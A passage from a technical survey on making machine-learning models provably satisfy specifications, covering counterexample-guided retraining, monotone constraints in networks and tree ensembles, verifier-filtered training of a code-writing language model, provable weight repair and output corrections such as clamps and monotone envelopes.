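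The second rule is that mopping within 0.6 m of a person must never score higher than mopping within 0.6 m of an animal. Twelve of the 15 runs needed at most 11 rounds and ended with a loss of 0.078 or less. The other three took 62, 97 and 136 rounds and ended at 0.105, 0.113 and 0.161. The longest run lasted more than 14 hours and added 118,480 artificial examples, about 13 times the number of real ones. By then the network was mostly fitting labels that a program had generated, which probably explains why its loss more than doubled.

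Retraining does not guarantee that the new network follows the rule before the next check. Training lowers the average error over all examples, so the new network may break the rule even on the counterexamples in its training data.

Labelling counterexamples is easier when the right answer is available for every input. In *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict where a database stores the record for a given key. The records are sorted by key, so even a missing key has a correct position between its two neighbours. The rule requires each prediction to be within 1,000 places of the correct position, and the label for any counterexample can be looked up in the database.

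In other applications the specification gives only a limit. Suppose a rule requires $f(x) < 10$ whenever $x < 10$, and the verifier finds that $f(5) = 20$. The right output could be anything below 10, such as 9 or −3, so Wei and colleagues leave out the label and add the term $\max(f(x) - 10,\ 0)$ to the loss. The term pushes the output down while it is above 10 and has no effect below 10, where the ordinary training data determine the output.

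Ouroboros also reduces the number of slow checks. Its verifier returns several counterexamples from different parts of the domain, and a generator adds further examples around them. Before each new check, the system tests the network on old counterexamples and, if it fails, retrains it without running the check. Training a network that predicts how long a program will need a piece of memory took 25 seconds, compared with 175 for a plain loop. The average speed-up over five applications was 2.8 times.

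Wei and colleagues compared accuracy for four of them:

| What the network predicts | Ordinary network, test data | Verified network, test data | Ordinary network, counterexamples | Verified network, counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime of a memory object | 86.0% | 87.6% | 23.2% | 100% |
| Size of a database query's result | 88.9% | 88.0% | 1.6% | 100% |
| Delay of a storage request | 96.1% | 97.7% | 1.9% | 100% |
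| Membership of a set | 99.9% | 99.5% | 4.7% | 78.6% |

The last network had to satisfy its rule only with a given probability, so it could pass the check without getting every counterexample right. On ordinary test data, two networks improved and two got worse, none by more than 1.6 percentage points. The storage network's rule, that a longer queue means a longer wait, is true, so the network may have improved because the added examples carried correct information that the original data lacked.

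Wei and colleagues also trained one database network in two ways. Adding counterexamples produced a verified network in 4 hours. Penalising the verifier's bounds during training, an approach close to certified training, had not succeeded after 24 hours. The comparison covers only this network, which has a single input, and they point out that good counterexamples are easier to find when a network has few inputs.

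### Penalties whose weight rises

A penalty makes the training algorithm pay for each violation. With the loss $J$ and the satisfaction functions $s_i$ from the repair problem, the algorithm minimises

$$J(\theta) + \sum_i \mu_i \max\big(0,\ -s_i(f_\theta(x_i))\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a counterexample and $\mu_i$ is the weight of its penalty. If the output at $x_i$ obeys the specification, the term is zero.

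The penalty's weight matters because fitting the data can conflict with obeying the rule. For example, suppose the loss on a single output $y$ is $(y - 1)^2$, which is lowest at 1, and the rule is $y \le 0$. With a penalty of $\mu \max(0, y)$, the total loss is lowest at $y = 1 - \mu/2$ as long as $\mu$ is below 2. A weight of 1 leaves the output at 0.5, which still breaks the rule, and a weight of 2 brings it to 0. In a real network nobody knows the necessary weight in advance, so the usual method is to start low and raise it.

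The repair tool in *SpecRepair* does this in three stages:

1. Search. An optimiser looks for the input on which the satisfaction functions reach their lowest value. It doesn't stop at the first negative value, because starting from the worst violations led to more successful repairs.
2. Penalised retraining. Every counterexample starts with a penalty weight of 1. The tool trains the network on the original data plus the penalties, starting from its current weights. It then doubles the weight for each counterexample that still breaks a rule and trains again, until none does.
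3. Verification. The tool repeats the search on the new network. If the search finds nothing, a verifier checks the whole domain. It may find a counterexample that the search missed, and the network then goes back to stage 2.

Running this falsifier first saves time, and the tool usually needs to run the verifier only once. After stage 2, the network satisfies the rules on all listed counterexamples, which adding training data cannot guarantee. Its compliance on all other inputs is not guaranteed until the verifier finishes.

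The main test used ACAS Xu, the set of 45 aircraft-avoidance networks on which Goldberger and colleagues also tried their method. Each network uses the distance between two aircraft and their directions and speeds to score five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It recommends the option with the lowest score. Most of the tests concerned the rule that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "no action" must never have the highest score, which would make it the least recommended option.

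*SpecRepair* compares its tool with three others. nRepair sends violating inputs to an altered copy of the network. DL2 trains with a penalty for broken rules but has no final check. The experimenters tried it with five fixed penalty weights. The third is Goldberger and colleagues' method. Each tool had three hours per case.

| Tool | Cases repaired with proof | Median agreement with the original network | Median time |
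| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpecRepair | 28 of 36 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 of 36 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 of 36 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Goldberger and colleagues | 0 of 35 | none repaired | 10,832 s |

SpecRepair ran out of time in six cases, and in the other two the verifier returned "unknown". DL2's poor result suggests that a penalty with a fixed weight and no check rarely removes every violation. However, the tools also differ in other ways, including the loss DL2 trains with.

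For ACAS Xu, the accuracy column measures how often the repaired network gave the same advice as the original. The experimenters compared the two on random inputs because the training data are not public. A score of 99.5% means that the repair changed the advice on 0.5% of those inputs, but it does not measure whether the original advice was good.

All 28 successful repairs concern a single rule, the one about a distant, slower aircraft. In three other cases, SpecRepair had to enforce two different rules, one at a time, and then five rules at once on a single network. It completed none of these repairs. Specifications usually contain several rules in practice, so the five-rule result matters more than one case in 36 suggests.

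Handwritten digits have real test data, so the loss of accuracy can be measured. The original network was 97.8% accurate. The experimenters used SpecRepair to make it robust to changes of up to 0.03 in each pixel of a single image. This succeeded for all 100 images, tried one at a time, and the median accuracy afterwards was 96.0%. Repairing the network for ten images at once lowered it to 93.1%. On colour photographs, accuracy instead rose from 58.6% to a median of 69.6%, presumably because the repair included more training on ordinary images.

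Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, also raise a penalty until a check succeeds, but they use only the check's pass or fail result and no counterexamples. Their specification is monotonicity, which means that the network's slope in a given feature is never negative. In every training step they draw 1,024 random points from the whole domain and penalise negative slopes there. After training, a solver looks for the lowest slope anywhere in the domain. If it is negative, they increase the penalty's weight and train again.

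For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the slope at a point is a sum over the neurons that are active there:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} a_i w_{i\ell}$$

Here $w_{i\ell}$ is the weight from feature $\ell$ to neuron $i$, and $a_i$ is the weight from that neuron to the output. The solver has to find the combination of active neurons with the lowest sum, among those that some input can produce. In the earlier example $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, the slope is 0, then 1, then 0, so the network passes. If the second neuron's output weight were −1.2 instead of −1, the slope would be −0.2 beyond $x = 0.5$ and the network would fail.

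Liu and colleagues squared their penalty and found that the lowest slope always ended up slightly below zero. The one-output example shows why this can happen. If the penalty is $\mu y^2$ instead of $\mu y$, the best compromise is $y = 1/(1 + \mu)$. A weight of 99 gives 0.01, and no finite weight gives exactly 0. They solved the problem by building a small positive constant into the penalty.

They also show why the penalty alone is not enough. They trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset on the risk of reoffending, with a penalty for four features that should only raise the risk. For one person in the data, changing several of these features together moved the prediction the wrong way, although varying any one of them separately never did. Plotting the prediction against each feature separately would have missed this counterexample.

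For deeper networks the solver's problem becomes too large, so Liu and colleagues split the network into blocks of two layers and check each block separately. If every block is monotone, the whole network is too. Like the tree-by-tree check, this test can fail on a model that obeys the rule. They therefore train every block to be monotone, which makes the proof easier but excludes some compliant networks, one of which might have been more accurate.

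### Constraints built into training

The guarantee can also be built into the model before training. For neural networks, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) describes the direct approach, which is to allow only weights that are zero or positive and to use activation functions that never fall. Each layer's output then rises or stays level when its input rises, and so does the output of the whole network. This holds whatever the training data, so no check is necessary.

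Ruling out negative weights limits the functions a network can represent. Liu and colleagues point out that a ReLU network without negative weights is always convex, so its curve can only get steeper. It cannot represent a risk that rises and then levels off. The two-neuron network above can, but only because it has a negative weight.

Tree ensembles handle this better because a tree's prediction can rise in steps of any size. XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees, builds each tree by choosing the splits with the largest gain, meaning the largest reduction in loss. Its code in *split_evaluator.h* enforces a monotone constraint in two steps. Suppose that risk must not fall as shaking increases, and let $w_L$ and $w_R$ be the values that a split on shaking would give to the sides with weaker and stronger shaking.

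$$\text{gain} = \begin{cases} \text{usual gain} & \text{if } w_L \le w_R \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A split in the wrong order therefore never wins. This is not sufficient, because the algorithm goes on to divide both sides by other features, and a later leaf on the weaker side could end up above its counterpart on the stronger side. So after every split on shaking, the program calculates the midpoint

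$$m = \frac{w_L + w_R}{2}$$

From then on, no leaf on the weaker side may have a value above $m$, and no leaf on the stronger side may have a value below $m$. If the best value for a leaf lies outside its limits, the leaf gets the nearest limit instead.

The midpoint rule is stricter than monotonicity requires. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, give an example for LightGBM, a similar program that used the same rule. A first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, so the midpoint is 0.45. A second split, on another feature, divides the right side into parts with 0.5 and 0.8. Some points on the left, in the same range of that other feature as the 0.8 part, have a true value of 0.7. Predicting 0.7 for them would keep the model monotonic, but the midpoint rule caps their prediction at 0.45.

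Auguste and colleagues propose two replacements. The faster compares each side with the current lowest value on the other side, and predicts 0.5. The slower compares only leaves that lie opposite each other, and predicts 0.7. On census data, their best method reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at its best point. The gain probably shrinks because the limits apply within a single tree, so later trees can add what an earlier tree was not allowed to predict.

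A constraint can also make a tree stop growing earlier than it needs to. According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, this happens because the faster training methods consider only a limited number of thresholds, and a constraint can eliminate all of them. The documentation suggests allowing more thresholds. It also describes a different rule, available since version 3.4, for trees that predict several outputs at once. If two values are in the wrong order, both sides get the same value.

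Because every tree is monotone, the training method guarantees the shaking rule for every possible input, including those outside Kumar's box. The solver's check then tests the software.

The groundwater rule is different because a monotone constraint only compares the model's outputs with each other, not with zero. Adding 100 to every logit of a model that satisfies the constraint leaves these comparisons unchanged, so the new model also satisfies it but may predict spreading everywhere. No set of monotone constraints can therefore guarantee that a logit is at most zero. This is why Kumar's most tightly restricted model, with constraints on all four features, could still break the groundwater rule. Its depth constraint made the logit fall with depth, but no constraint required it to fall below zero before 5 m.

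The constraints still help with such a rule, because they determine where the worst case is. If the logit can only rise or only fall as each of the four features increases, its highest value in the premise region occurs at a single corner, where groundwater is just deeper than 5 m and every other feature is at its riskiest limit. Evaluating the model at that point shows whether it satisfies the groundwater rule.

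The effect of a monotone constraint on accuracy depends on whether the data follow the rule. XGBoost's documentation illustrates this with simulated data in which the output rises overall but has a wave in it. The unconstrained model captures the wave, while the constrained model flattens it. The constraint removes information here because the wave is part of the true relationship, but it would have improved the model if the wave had been noise.

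*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compares models trained with and without constraints on five real credit datasets, using the same data splits and settings for both. The constraints reduced AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random customer who repaid, by between practically zero and about 2.9% in relative terms. The loss was usually below 0.2% on large datasets and highest on smaller ones with many constrained features. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since a true rule should help most where data are scarce. However, the smallest dataset has only 300 test cases, which makes differences of this size hard to measure.

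### Training language models on verified outputs

Language models that write programs allow a different kind of loop, in which the verifier checks the model's output instead of the model itself. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The model receives a specification and must write a program that meets it, along with any hints Verus needs for a proof. For example, the specification for a function that finds the largest number in a list would require it to return a number that is in the list and that no other element exceeds.

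Each round has four steps:

1. The model, called the solver, writes ten candidate programs for every specification in the collection.
2. Verus checks them all.
3. The researchers train the original model on the accepted programs, using at most one for each specification. The result is the solver for the next round.
4. A second model, the proposer, writes new specifications. Its instructions include earlier ones, labelled by how often the solver succeeded, and ask for a particular level of difficulty.

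Wilf and colleagues started from a model with 3 billion parameters and 274 specifications. To test whether repetition helps, they fixed the total number of new specifications at 1,000. When the proposer wrote all of them in one round, the trained model solved 21.0% of the problems on the first attempt. With five rounds of 200, it solved 42.3%. The pattern was the same for larger totals; with 4,000 new specifications, the figures were 28.0% and 46.9%. Since the totals were equal in each comparison, the improvement must come from updating the proposer and solver between rounds. An improved solver can solve harder problems, which then become training data, and the proposer can write specifications suited to the solver's current level.

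These percentages are for the same 274 problems the loop started from, although the model never saw human solutions to them. On two other sets of problems, a larger version of the experiment reached 25.3% and 16.2%. Training only on verified solutions to the starting problems reached 11.0% on both.

The verifier accounted for much of the gain. When Wilf and colleagues trained on all candidate programs, whether or not Verus had accepted them, first-try success on the starting problems fell from 65.6% to 31.8%. Ordinary software tests would have been a weaker filter. Wilf and colleagues point out that a program meant to recognise prime numbers would pass a test that tries only the number 3, even if the program only checked whether its input equals 3.

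Verus also rejects some correct programs, usually because they lack a hint that the proof needs. Penalising the model for rejected programs would sometimes have discouraged correct answers, so Wilf and colleagues trained it only on accepted programs.

The proofs in this loop are universal, but they are about programs. If Verus accepts a program $y$ for a specification $q$, then

$$\forall z \text{ that } q \text{ permits as input}:\ y(z) \text{ satisfies } q$$

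The corresponding statement about the language model $M$ would be

$$\forall q:\ M(q) \text{ satisfies } q$$

and nobody has proved that. It is in fact false, because after five rounds more than half of the model's first attempts at the starting problems still failed. A thousand accepted programs are a thousand separate proofs, and none of them covers the program that the model will write for the next specification. The model's own compliance is therefore an estimate from samples.

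Accuracy and compliance do not trade off in this setting because both are measured by whether the verifier accepts the answer. Retraining could still make the model worse at other tasks, such as writing ordinary code, but the tests would not show this because all three sets of problems consist of programs for Verus to check.

Anyone who uses such a model can run Verus on each new program and discard those that fail. That safeguard works just as well with the untrained model, but the training changes how many programs pass.

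## Fixing a model by editing its weights or correcting its outputs

Retraining can change every weight in a model, so engineers have to check the new model again to find out whether it complies. They can fix a violation more directly by calculating a change to a few weights that provably removes it, or by correcting the model's outputs without changing its weights. Both methods come with a proof, but it may cover much less than the whole domain.

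### Solving for the smallest change

Changing a ReLU network's weights just enough to satisfy a specification is NP-hard, even when only one layer is changed, because a neuron's weights determine both how large its output is and which inputs switch it on. A small change to the weights can switch neurons on or off, and the network's output then follows a different formula. If the output depended linearly on the layer's weights, the repair would be a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

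Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, get around this by running two copies of the network. The switching copy never changes, and it determines which neurons are on for a given input. The value copy calculates the output, using the on-off pattern from the switching copy. The engineer edits one layer of the value copy. For any fixed input $x$, the new output is then exactly

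$$f_\Delta(x) = f(x) + J(x)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ lists the weight changes and $J(x)$ contains numbers calculated from the original network. Limits on the output therefore become linear constraints on $\Delta$, and the solver looks for the $\Delta$ with the smallest total change.

One of their examples is, for positive inputs, the network

$$f(x) = -\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

with the rule that the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The network breaks this rule, since its output falls to −1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. The rule covers infinitely many inputs, but between 0.5 and 1, and again between 1 and 1.5, the output is a straight line. A straight line stays within limits if both of its ends do, so only the inputs 0.5, 1 and 1.5 matter. Let $\delta$ be the change in the weight from $x$ to the first neuron, which is 1 at the start. If nothing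 else changes, the rule requires

$$-0.8 \le -0.5 - 0.5\delta \le -0.4$$
$$-0.8 \le -1 - \delta \le -0.4$$
$$-0.8 \le -1 - 1.5\delta \le -0.4$$

The only solution is $\delta = -0.2$. The new outputs at the three inputs are −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, and the rule also holds at every input between them. Two of these outputs lie exactly on the limits, which is typical when the change is as small as possible and leaves no margin for rounding errors.

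Using two copies can make the output jump where a neuron switches on or off. If the second neuron's weight on $x$ rose from 1 to 1.5, the switching copy would still turn that neuron on at $x = 1$, but the neuron's value there would be 0.5 instead of 0. The constraints therefore have to hold on both sides of every such border.

If the solver proves that no solution exists, no edit to that layer of the value copy can satisfy the specification. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair an image classifier on 752 photographs that such models often get wrong, testing ten layers separately. Seven could be repaired, two provably could not, and the attempt on the last one ran out of time.

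### What happens to other inputs

A small change to a network's weights can change its behaviour a lot, so Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how their edits affected the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs, which it had mostly handled well, and on new inputs similar to the repaired ones. They compared the results with those of fine-tuning, which means further training the network on the inputs it had got wrong.

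| Repaired inputs | Method | Effect on ordinary inputs | Effect on similar inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 752 photographs | weight edit | 5.3 points of accuracy lost | not measured |
| 752 photographs | fine-tuning | 13.4 to 15.4 points lost | not measured |
| 100 digits, from clear to foggy | weight edit | 2.4 points lost | 42.9 points gained |
| 100 digits, from clear to foggy | fine-tuning, two settings | 3.2 or 31.4 points lost | 60.0 or 37.7 points gained |
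| Ten slices of an aircraft rule | weight edit | none of 5,466 lost | 94.7% fixed |
| Ten slices of an aircraft rule | fine-tuning | 650 of 5,466 lost | about 96% fixed |

The edits did less damage than fine-tuning in every row, but the comparison is slightly biased in their favour. For the photographs, the 5.3-point figure is for the best-performing layer, which the experimenters picked using the same images on which they report the damage. For the digits, fine-tuning with a well-chosen setting gained far more on similar images while doing nearly the same damage. The weight edit, unlike fine-tuning, came with a guarantee for every blend between each clear digit and its foggy version.

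Such a proof may cover only part of the region where a rule applies, as it does for the aircraft rule. That region has five features, but finding all the borders where neurons switch is practical only in one or two dimensions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten flat slices through the region. The repaired network provably obeys the rule on those slices, but it still broke the rule on 290 of the 5,466 other counterexamples they had collected.

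### Keeping the original architecture

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, removed both the second copy and the need to find the borders. Their tool, APRNN, describes a region by its corners, but correcting the corners alone is not enough. In one of their examples, the output must lie between 0 and 0.4 for every $x$ from 1.5 to 3. Repairing the two ends gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 there, but the output at $x = 2$, where a neuron switches on, is 0.532.

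APRNN therefore adjusts the weights so that no neuron switches inside the region. The output across the region is then a straight line, so correcting its ends is enough. In the example, the ends become 0.1 and 0.4. Keeping a neuron on (or off) at every corner is a linear constraint on the weights of one layer, so finding the new weights is again a linear program. These constraints are stricter than the specification, so a repair may exist even if APRNN finds no solution.

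Three models that classify digits were each repaired for 100 foggy images. With APRNN, they lost 1.3 to 2.7 points of accuracy on clear digits and gained 19 to 32 points on other foggy ones. With the 2021 method, they lost 2.1 to 9.6 points and gained 7 to 23. APRNN may do better because it can also change the biases (the constants that neurons add to their sums) in all later layers.

Tao and colleagues also repaired one of the aircraft networks for its entire valid input space. They divided the parts of that space where five safety rules apply into 27,600 pieces, and APRNN took 102 seconds to find weights that provably satisfy all five rules on every piece, without a separate verifier. SpecRepair did not complete a repair with five rules. Tao and colleagues report only the time and the guarantee for this repair, so its effect on accuracy is unclear. In a smaller repair, which covered 24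 boxes around known violations, the network broke the rules at 0.6% of the points where it had previously obeyed them.

The method suits models with few features, because a box with $d$ features has $2^d$ corners, which is 32 for the aircraft network but about 10²³⁶ for a digit image with 784 pixels. For images, Tao and colleagues used regions with few corners. They rotated a foggy "8" to seven angles and required the network to recognise every blend of the seven pictures. A blend of two rotated images is not the same as an image rotated halfway, so the proof does not cover the angles in between. Accuracy on those angles still rose from 36% to 99%.

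Provable repair can handle much larger networks when it covers only a short list of inputs. APRNN corrected 50 images in each of two classifiers, with 60 million and 144 million parameters, where the 2021 method ran out of memory. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, extends the approach to a newer type of image classifier, again with a guarantee for the listed images. However, in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that solver-based repair often struggles with large networks, and they search for better weights without a proof.

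All these tools are for neural networks. A tree ensemble would not need a second copy because, if the splits stay fixed, its logit is a sum of leaf values and so is already linear in them. The difficulty would be the number of boxes, since each one adds a constraint.

### ProF: proving fairness for chosen groups

Individual fairness is harder to write as linear constraints because it requires similar people to get the same decision without specifying which decision. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ProF. For each person $x$, it defines a group $S(x)$ of everyone who matches $x$ in all features except protected ones such as gender, race or age. A looser version also allows small differences in another feature, such as one working hour per week.

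ProF starts with 100 people from the training data and repairs the network for their groups in two steps. The first step deals with all layers except the last. For each value that these layers pass to the last layer, interval bounds give a range that holds for everyone in a group. ProF then trains the network to narrow these ranges while also minimizing the usual loss on up to 500 training examples, to limit the drop in accuracy. If the ranges shrank to single points, the last layer would receive the same values for everyone in a group. In practice the ranges only become narrower, so this step does not prove that the network treats everyone in a group the same.

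The proof comes from the second step, which changes the last layer. Let $L_i$ and $U_i$ be lower and upper bounds on the new output over group $i$. ProF looks for the smallest change in the last layer's weights and bias such that

$$L_i \ge 0 \ \text{ or }\ U_i < 0 \qquad \text{for every group } i$$

so that the whole group gets a yes or the whole group gets a no. A linear program cannot contain an "or". ProF therefore adds a variable $z_i$ that can only be 0 or 1, and a very large constant $M$:

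$$L_i \ge -M(1 - z_i), \qquad U_i < M z_i$$

If $z_i = 1$, the first condition forces a yes for the group and the second has no effect. If $z_i = 0$, the second condition forces a no and the first has no effect. The problem is therefore a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per group, regardless of the network's size.

The bounds have to be tight, because loose ones force unnecessary changes. Ma and colleagues use a small network to explain this:

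$$y = 1 - 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 6x_2) - 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 6x_2)$$

Here $x_1$ is the protected feature and ranges from 0 to 8, while $x_2$ ranges from −1 to 1. The output is 0.2 at (4, 0) and −0.6 at (8, 1), so two similar people get different decisions. Interval bounds put each ReLU between 0 and 14, and their sum at up to 28. Under these bounds, guaranteeing a yes for everyone would require shrinking both weights from 0.1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. But no input brings both ReLUs to 14, because one needs $x_2 = 1$ and the other needs $x_2 = -1$. ProF therefore uses linear bounds that keep track of $x_1$ and $x_2$. These limit the sum to 19.6, so weights of 0.051 are small enough. The true maximum is 16, which would allow weights of 0.0625.

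These linear bounds create a new problem because the worst case now depends on weights that the solver is still choosing. Ma and colleagues solve it with duality, a standard result that lets them replace a linear program's minimum with another program's maximum. In the new program, the unknown weights no longer multiply other unknowns.

They tested ProF on nine combinations of a dataset and a protected feature, and compared it with three other repair methods. The strongest was GRFT, which trains the network to give similar outputs to pairs of people it had treated differently. The table shows the average share of people for whom someone in the same group got a different decision:

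| Where measured | Before repair | GRFT | ProF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of the 100 chosen people | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Everyone in the dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |

In relative terms, ProF reduced unfairness by 95.93% on the datasets and 93.16% on random inputs, while GRFT reduced it by 71.44% and 72.67%. Only the 0% in the first row is proved, because the proof covers only the neighbourhoods of the 100 chosen inputs. The other two rows are estimates of how far the repair spread beyond them.

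Random sampling may also make the repair look more complete than it is. Ma and colleagues ran four tools that search for unfair decisions, and on average these still found 5% to 16% as many as before the repair. In the worst case, one tool still found 74% as many in an income-prediction model that ProF had repaired for racial unfairness.

ProF reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points on average, compared with 3.32 for GRFT. The simplest method, which retrains the network on copies of the data with the protected feature changed, reduced it by 1.81. ProF's reductions ranged from 0.2 points on bank marketing data to 3.6 points for age on COMPAS. On the German credit data, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.7%, and the repaired models made no unfair decisions on any input tested. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so a model that approved everyone would have nearly the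 same accuracy and make no unfair decisions. The published figures do not rule out that the repair produced something close to such a model.

### From lookup tables to clamps

The simplest output correction is a lookup table, which stores the right answers for a list of inputs and returns them in place of the model's. Tao and colleagues included one in their tests on foggy digits. It took less than a second to build and did not worsen results on clear digits, but it did not improve results on foggy digits that were not on the list.

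REASSURE, an earlier tool in the same tests, adds a small patch network for each faulty region in which the original network is linear. It also left accuracy on other foggy digits unchanged, but each patch makes the network larger. Repairing 500 regions increased one network from 150,000 parameters to 318 million, and the repaired network took a minute to classify one image.

A clamp covers a whole premise region with a single line of code. If the specification requires the output to lie between $a$ and $b$ for every input in $X_i$, the corrected system is

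$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \min(\max(f(x),\ a),\ b) & \text{if } x \in X_i \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the robot arm's safe range, $a = -0.35$ and $b = 0.35$, so the clamp returns 0.35 m when the network predicts 0.55 m. The system satisfies the specification whatever the network's weights are, so the proof needs no verifier and stays valid after retraining. The earlier line of code for the groundwater rule is also a clamp, but with only an upper limit.

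If the rule is true, a clamp cannot increase the error on any input, because the correct value lies between $a$ and $b$ and moving an output from outside this range to the nearest limit brings it closer to that value. The clamped output may still be far off, for example if the arm's true position is 0.1 m. If the data contradict the rule, the clamp can turn correct answers into wrong ones. This can happen with Zavatteri and colleagues' mopping rule, because people's ratings usually disagreed with it.

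Clamping a model's output to satisfy one rule can break another. Suppose that the output must never fall as $x$ rises, and that it must be at most 0 when $x > 5$. A model that gives 0.3 at $x = 4.9$ and 0.4 at $x = 5.1$ satisfies the first rule. Clamping the output at 5.1 to 0 satisfies the second rule but breaks the first, because the output now falls from 0.3 to 0. Together, the two rules require the output to be at most 0 for every $x$, though neither rule alone requires this.

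### COMET's monotone envelope

Monotonicity needs a different correction, because no single output breaks the rule. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, solve this with a tool called COMET, which compares each prediction with the model's outputs on other inputs. Let $S$ be the set of features in which the output must not fall. The upper envelope of a model $f$ is

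$$f^u(x) = \max\{f(x') : x'_i \le x_i \text{ for } i \in S,\ \ x'_j = x_j \text{ for } j \notin S\}$$

The system returns the model's highest output over all inputs whose chosen features are equal to or lower than those of $x$ and whose other features are identical. The lower envelope takes the lowest output over all inputs whose chosen features are equal or higher, again with the other features identical.

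For example, suppose that a predicted house price must not fall as the number of rooms rises, and that a model gives these invented prices (in thousands):

| Rooms | Model | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 260 | 260 | 240 |
| 4 | 240 | 260 | 240 |

The model breaks the rule between three and four rooms. The upper envelope raises the price for four rooms, and the lower envelope reduces the price for three.

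The upper envelope is monotone for any model. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ differ only in features from $S$, and that $y$ is at least as high in each of them. Then every input included in the maximum for $x$ is also included in the maximum for $y$. Adding inputs cannot lower a maximum, so $f^u(x) \le f^u(y)$. When $S$ contains several features, the search has to vary all of them together. Sivaraman and colleagues show that taking the worst violation in each feature separately can produce a function that is not monotone.

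The lower envelope also resolves the conflict between the two rules above. It never exceeds the function it starts from, because $x$ is one of the points it minimizes over. An engineer can therefore clamp the output and then take the lower envelope of the clamped model. The result never falls as $x$ rises, and it is still at most 0 when $x > 5$.

COMET cannot calculate the envelope in advance, so it calls a solver for every prediction. On a network with 12 neurons per layer, this added a few seconds at most, and the delay grew with the size of the network. Finding the worst violation anywhere in the domain took 48 minutes for the same data, because the solver had to search for both inputs of the pair. A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable for a loan application but not for avoiding a collision. The system also needs a fallback in case the solver doesn't finish in time. For tree ensembles,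 a tool such as Veritas could do the search, since it already searches for the largest logit in a region.

Sivaraman and colleagues tested the envelope on four datasets, choosing the upper or lower version by its error on the training data:

| Dataset | Test inputs involved in a violation | Original model | With envelope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income) | 1% to 20% | 84% accuracy | 84% |
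| Heart disease | 75% to 99% | 85% accuracy | 85% |
| Auto MPG (fuel use) | 6% to 55% | squared error 9.33 | 9.19 to 9.63 |
| Boston (house prices) | 8% to 17% | squared error 14.37 | 14.02 to 14.19 |

The ranges cover different choices of monotone features. On the heart disease data, accuracy did not change even though nearly every patient was involved in a violation. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a prediction falls, and most corrections were probably too small to move one across. Each test set had only about 61 patients, so one changed diagnosis would shift accuracy by 1.6 points. On Auto MPG, the error rose by at most 3%, much less than it varied between different splits of the data.

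### Retraining inside the envelope

COMET can also retrain the network before it applies the envelope. For each training example, the solver finds the inputs that would set its upper and lower envelopes, and COMET adds these counterexamples to the training data. In classification, each counterexample gets the label of its training example. In regression, the example and its counterexamples all get the average of the model's predictions for them, which brings the outputs closer together. COMET repeats this for 40 rounds.

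On average, retraining reduced the number of test inputs with counterexamples by 62%. The number fell from 84 to 0 for working hours on the Adult data, but only from 60 to 40 for two features on the heart data, so retraining alone does not guarantee that every counterexample is removed. Retraining also reduced the error on Auto MPG from 9.33 to between 8.63 and 9.08, and on Boston from 14.37 to 12.24 or 11.66. Accuracy on the other two datasets stayed the same or rose by a point.

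With the envelope added, the retrained models are provably monotone and still more accurate than the originals on both regression datasets. Their error was 8.81 to 9.11 on Auto MPG and 11.07 or 11.54 on Boston. Two network designs that are monotone by construction had errors of at least 9.91 and 13.34 on Auto MPG. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that requiring monotonicity keeps the network from fitting noise. This makes sense when the required relationship is true, such as that heavier cars travel fewer miles per gallon.

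More compliance did not always make predictions more accurate, though. When the researchers selected the retrained network with the fewest counterexamples instead of the one with the lowest training error, its envelope had a higher error than the original model.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Inputs covered by the proof | Specifications | Cost at prediction time | Side effects in tests |
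| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | listed inputs, or regions with one or two dimensions | linear limits on the outputs | up to twice the calculation | up to 9.6 points of accuracy lost |
| APRNN | listed inputs, or regions given by their corners | linear limits on the outputs | none | up to 3 points lost; unknown for the whole-domain repair |
| ProF | groups around chosen inputs | individual fairness | none | 2.3 points lost on average |
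| Clamp | the whole premise region | limits on single outputs | almost none | can break other rules |
| COMET envelope | the whole domain | monotonicity | a solver call each time | error between 2% lower and 3% higher; accuracy unchanged |
| COMET retraining alone | none | monotonicity | none | error 3% to 19% lower; accuracy unchanged or slightly higher |

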